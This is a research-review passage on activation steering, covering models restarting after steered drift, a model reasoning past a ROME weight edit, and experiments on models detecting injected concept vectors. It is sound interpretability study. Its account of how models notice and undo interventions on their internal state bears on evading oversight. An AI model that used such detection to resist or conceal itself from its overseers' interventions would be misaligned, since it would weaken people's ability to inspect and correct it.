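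In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while its activations were steered towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

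With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The other four models improved after a restart in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

The ability seems to appear only in the largest model, and McKenzie and colleagues tested only one model of that size. The next largest, Gemma 2 27B, belongs to a different family, and they say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model at a shallower relative depth (41 per cent) than the others (48 to 62 per cent). They counted only restarts that the model stated explicitly, so a smaller model that returned to the subject without comment would have scored zero.

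Recovery also depended on steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. When they varied the strength, recovery was most common slightly below these settings. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

An instruction to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic raised the larger Llama model's restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. The instruction had less effect on smaller models. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

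The model seems to restart mostly in response to the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and nearly always succeeded. But the text does not fully explain what happened afterwards. Under the same steering, the model's answers improved about twice as much after it corrected itself as they did when the researchers started them with an on-topic passage of equal length.

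Recovery is unlikely to explain the Llama 2 trend, because it occurred in fewer than one answer in 25 and a model choosing between (A) and (B) can't make a second attempt. Recovery may also interfere less with weight edits. A false statement about the Eiffel Tower stays on topic, so an edited model would need to detect a conflict with something else it had learned. The DeepSeek model that overcame a ROME edit by reasoning had only eight billion parameters, so this kind of recovery does not require a very large model.

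### Noticing a change to the internal state

A model might also detect steering before its text goes wrong. Tests of this usually follow the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports Jack Lindsey's experiments on Claude. A researcher records the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The researcher then adds the resulting vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought.

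A correct "yes" is weak evidence on its own that a model has detected an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes success on such yes-or-no questions to a general shift in the model's output scores. The model in that experiment favoured "no" by 3.96 units of log odds before any injection, so a vector that pushed every answer towards "yes" by four units would flip the response even if the model had detected nothing. Naming the injected word is not decisive either, since adding a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore measures detection, false alarms and correct naming separately.

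In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3 per cent of concept injections into the earlier part of a conversation. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected (1.05 bits, up from 0.61), which a general push towards "yes" would not explain. Even without the document, the model's internal vectors showed signs of detection, but these weakened in the last layers.

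The ability is therefore not confined to the largest models, and changing the prompt can make it appear in a model that seemed to lack it. This also makes it harder to interpret the failure of Llama 3.1 405B to detect any of 400 injections. If it had the same 0.3 per cent detection rate as the Qwen model without the document, it would detect none of 400 injections about 30 per cent of the time.
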